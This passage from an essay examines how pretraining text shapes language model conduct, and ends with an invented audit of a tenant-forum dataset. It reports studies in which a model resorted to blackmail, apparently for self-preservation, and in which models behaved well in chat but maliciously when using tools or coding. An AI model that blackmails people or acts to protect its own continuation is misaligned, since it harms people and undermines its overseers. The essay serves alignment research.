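Anthropic's public explanation was more specific than what its experiments showed. The company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The essay *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* accepts that pretraining influences behaviour but disputes that the experiments point to text about evil AI. ("Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about.) The model could have learned blackmail from the many stories in which people blackmail each other, and cast itself as the disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning could have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about admirable AI might have suppressed the behaviour just as well.

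A reader's reply to the essay defends Anthropic's reasoning, arguing that the stories show that expectations from pretraining affect behaviour even after normal post-training, and that the success of other remedies doesn't count against this. The reader also suspects that the contrived scenario played a large part, since details like the affair serve no purpose in the story unless somebody uses them.

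In the experiment with stories, the baseline model was trained without the extra documents, so the comparison doesn't show what 14 million tokens of stories about something else would have done. To identify the cause of the blackmail, researchers would have to pretrain one model without text about evil AI and another without stories of human blackmail. The second model would be more relevant to the skew in text about people. If it committed less blackmail, that would show that depictions of human wrongdoing influence how an AI behaves.

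### When good behaviour depends on the setting

Other research suggests that a model can do well in ordinary tests and still behave badly in other settings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard safety training made a model behave well in chat but not when it used tools to complete tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers first trained models on insecure code, which can make them malicious in general, and then on increasing amounts of helpful and harmless conversation. Malicious answers became rarer in the standard test, but they persisted when the model received instructions for a coding task, even after training on the largest amount of conversation. Retuning also only partly repaired the "Brain Rot" models.

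Training a model on examples of good conduct can make it behave badly in other contexts. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on conduct that was right in one context and tested them in another where the same conduct was wrong. The rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. Every training example was acceptable in its original context, so checking the examples one by one would not have revealed the problem.

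Pretraining data may also affect how far bad behaviour spreads when a model is later trained to misbehave in one narrow area. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with an artificial dataset, varying the share of bad examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the rate of spread to other areas was 15% to 18% whatever the share, but on the hardest task it rose from about 7% to 15% as the share increased. These proportions are far from those of any real corpus, but the result is a reason for caution about adding hostile text to pretraining in the hope of improving post-training.

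### A model that can't recognise malice

Any of these remedies can go too far. Suppose Linda shows David's reference to a chatbot and asks whether it will help her get the job. A model whose developers have filtered spite out of the training text and rewarded generous interpretations may tell her how thoughtful David has been. It would make the same kind of mistake with a fraudster's friendly email or a controlling partner's "concern".

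Longpre and colleagues' results show how filtering can contribute to this, and the charitable ratings of Dr Bauer suggest that some assistants already lean that way. Training a model to give neighbours the benefit of the doubt could also lead it to do the same for suspicious insurance claims, if the behaviour carries over in the way *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes.

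An accuracy score can hide the problem because malice is rare. If 10 of 1,000 messages are malicious, a model that labels every message harmless classifies 990 correctly. Another model that finds 8 of the 10 malicious messages but mislabels 50 harmless ones classifies only 948 correctly. The first model is more accurate but useless for detecting malice. Developers should separately report how many malicious messages a model finds and how many harmless ones it misjudges.

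Documents that show bad intentions and how someone responded to them may do less harm than documents that show no bad intentions. In Tice and colleagues' examples of good behavior, the AI often considered the bad action and explained why it was wrong. For documents about human conduct, a developer could include accounts of how someone noticed a fraud, along with accounts of suspicions that proved unfounded.

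### A worked audit

In this invented example, a team has a corpus of a trillion tokens and wants to add 20 billion from a forum for tenants and landlords.

The team starts by having two people independently classify 1,000 passages from the forum, chosen at random rather than by toxicity score. They find that 6% are hostile to another user and 31%, give or take about 3 points, are polite reports of somebody behaving badly. A toxicity filter would therefore miss most of what could skew the model's expectations. The team also measures how much of the text comes from the most active users and how much is already in the corpus.

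Next, the team needs a record of real conduct. Several letting agencies provide unpublished logs of all 2,000 repair requests they received in a year, and the team confirms a sample with the tenants. Landlords refused or ignored 12% of the requests. This figure applies only to those agencies, so the test questions must describe similar homes and landlords. Before any training, the team writes down how much change it will accept on each measure.

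It then trains three versions of the model, which differ only in the extra 20 billion tokens. One receives the forum text, one receives more of the existing corpus, and one receives calm writing about housing, matched to the forum for length and date. The team holds everything else constant:

- the amount of text and the point in training at which it appears
- the learning rate and other training settings
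- the post-training examples and ratings
- the test questions, instructions and judges.

Three runs of each version would mean training nine models, which would cost about $315,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid. A cheaper first step is to add a sample of each text to an existing base model at the end of its training. Late additions had the larger effect on base models in their experiment, so this should be a fairly severe test. A good result would still need to be confirmed with the real mixture.

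The team tests each model before and after post-training. These are the averages for the finished assistants, comparing the forum text with more of the existing corpus:

| Measure | Real figure | Existing corpus | Forum text | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemptuous replies to friendly users | – | 0.4% | 0.5% | it rises by 0.5 points |
| Predicted share of repair requests refused or ignored | 12% | 15% | 27% | the error grows by 5 points |
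| Malicious messages recognised | – | 80% | 84% | it falls by 5 points |
| Harmless messages judged malicious | – | 6% | 13% | it rises by 3 points |
| Variation in opinions explained by being a tenant or landlord | 10% | 22% | 24% | it rises by 5 points |

The new model is still polite and slightly better at recognising malice. But its estimate of how often repairs are neglected is more than double the real rate, and it accuses twice as many innocent people, so the team should not release it. Testing only its politeness would not have revealed these problems.

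Chance is unlikely to explain the error about repairs. The observed difference is 12 points, and if the prediction varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points. For the measures that seem acceptable, the team should check that the whole margin of error is within the limit, because otherwise it could pass its own audit by testing too little.

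The forum text hardly changed the last measure, but both models exaggerate the difference between tenants and landlords. This is a reason not to sell either model as a source of simulated tenants, though it doesn't justify rejecting the forum text.

The team should also stop the release if the model behaves well in chat but becomes contemptuous when it handles tenants' email by itself or is told to match the other person's tone. If only the base model does badly, the team doesn't have to stop the release, since post-training may correct the problem, but it should test the assistant in more settings.

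The version trained on calm writing about housing helps the team choose a remedy. If that version also predicts that landlords neglect 27% of repairs, removing insults from the forum won't help, because the problem comes from which housing experiences people choose to write about. The team could then add documents based on complete repair logs, or label the forum as a place where people bring problems. If the calm version predicts 15%, the team can look for what sets the forum apart, starting with its hostile posts and its most active users. Either way, the team has to repeat the audit after the change, with new questions that it didn't use to choose the remedy.
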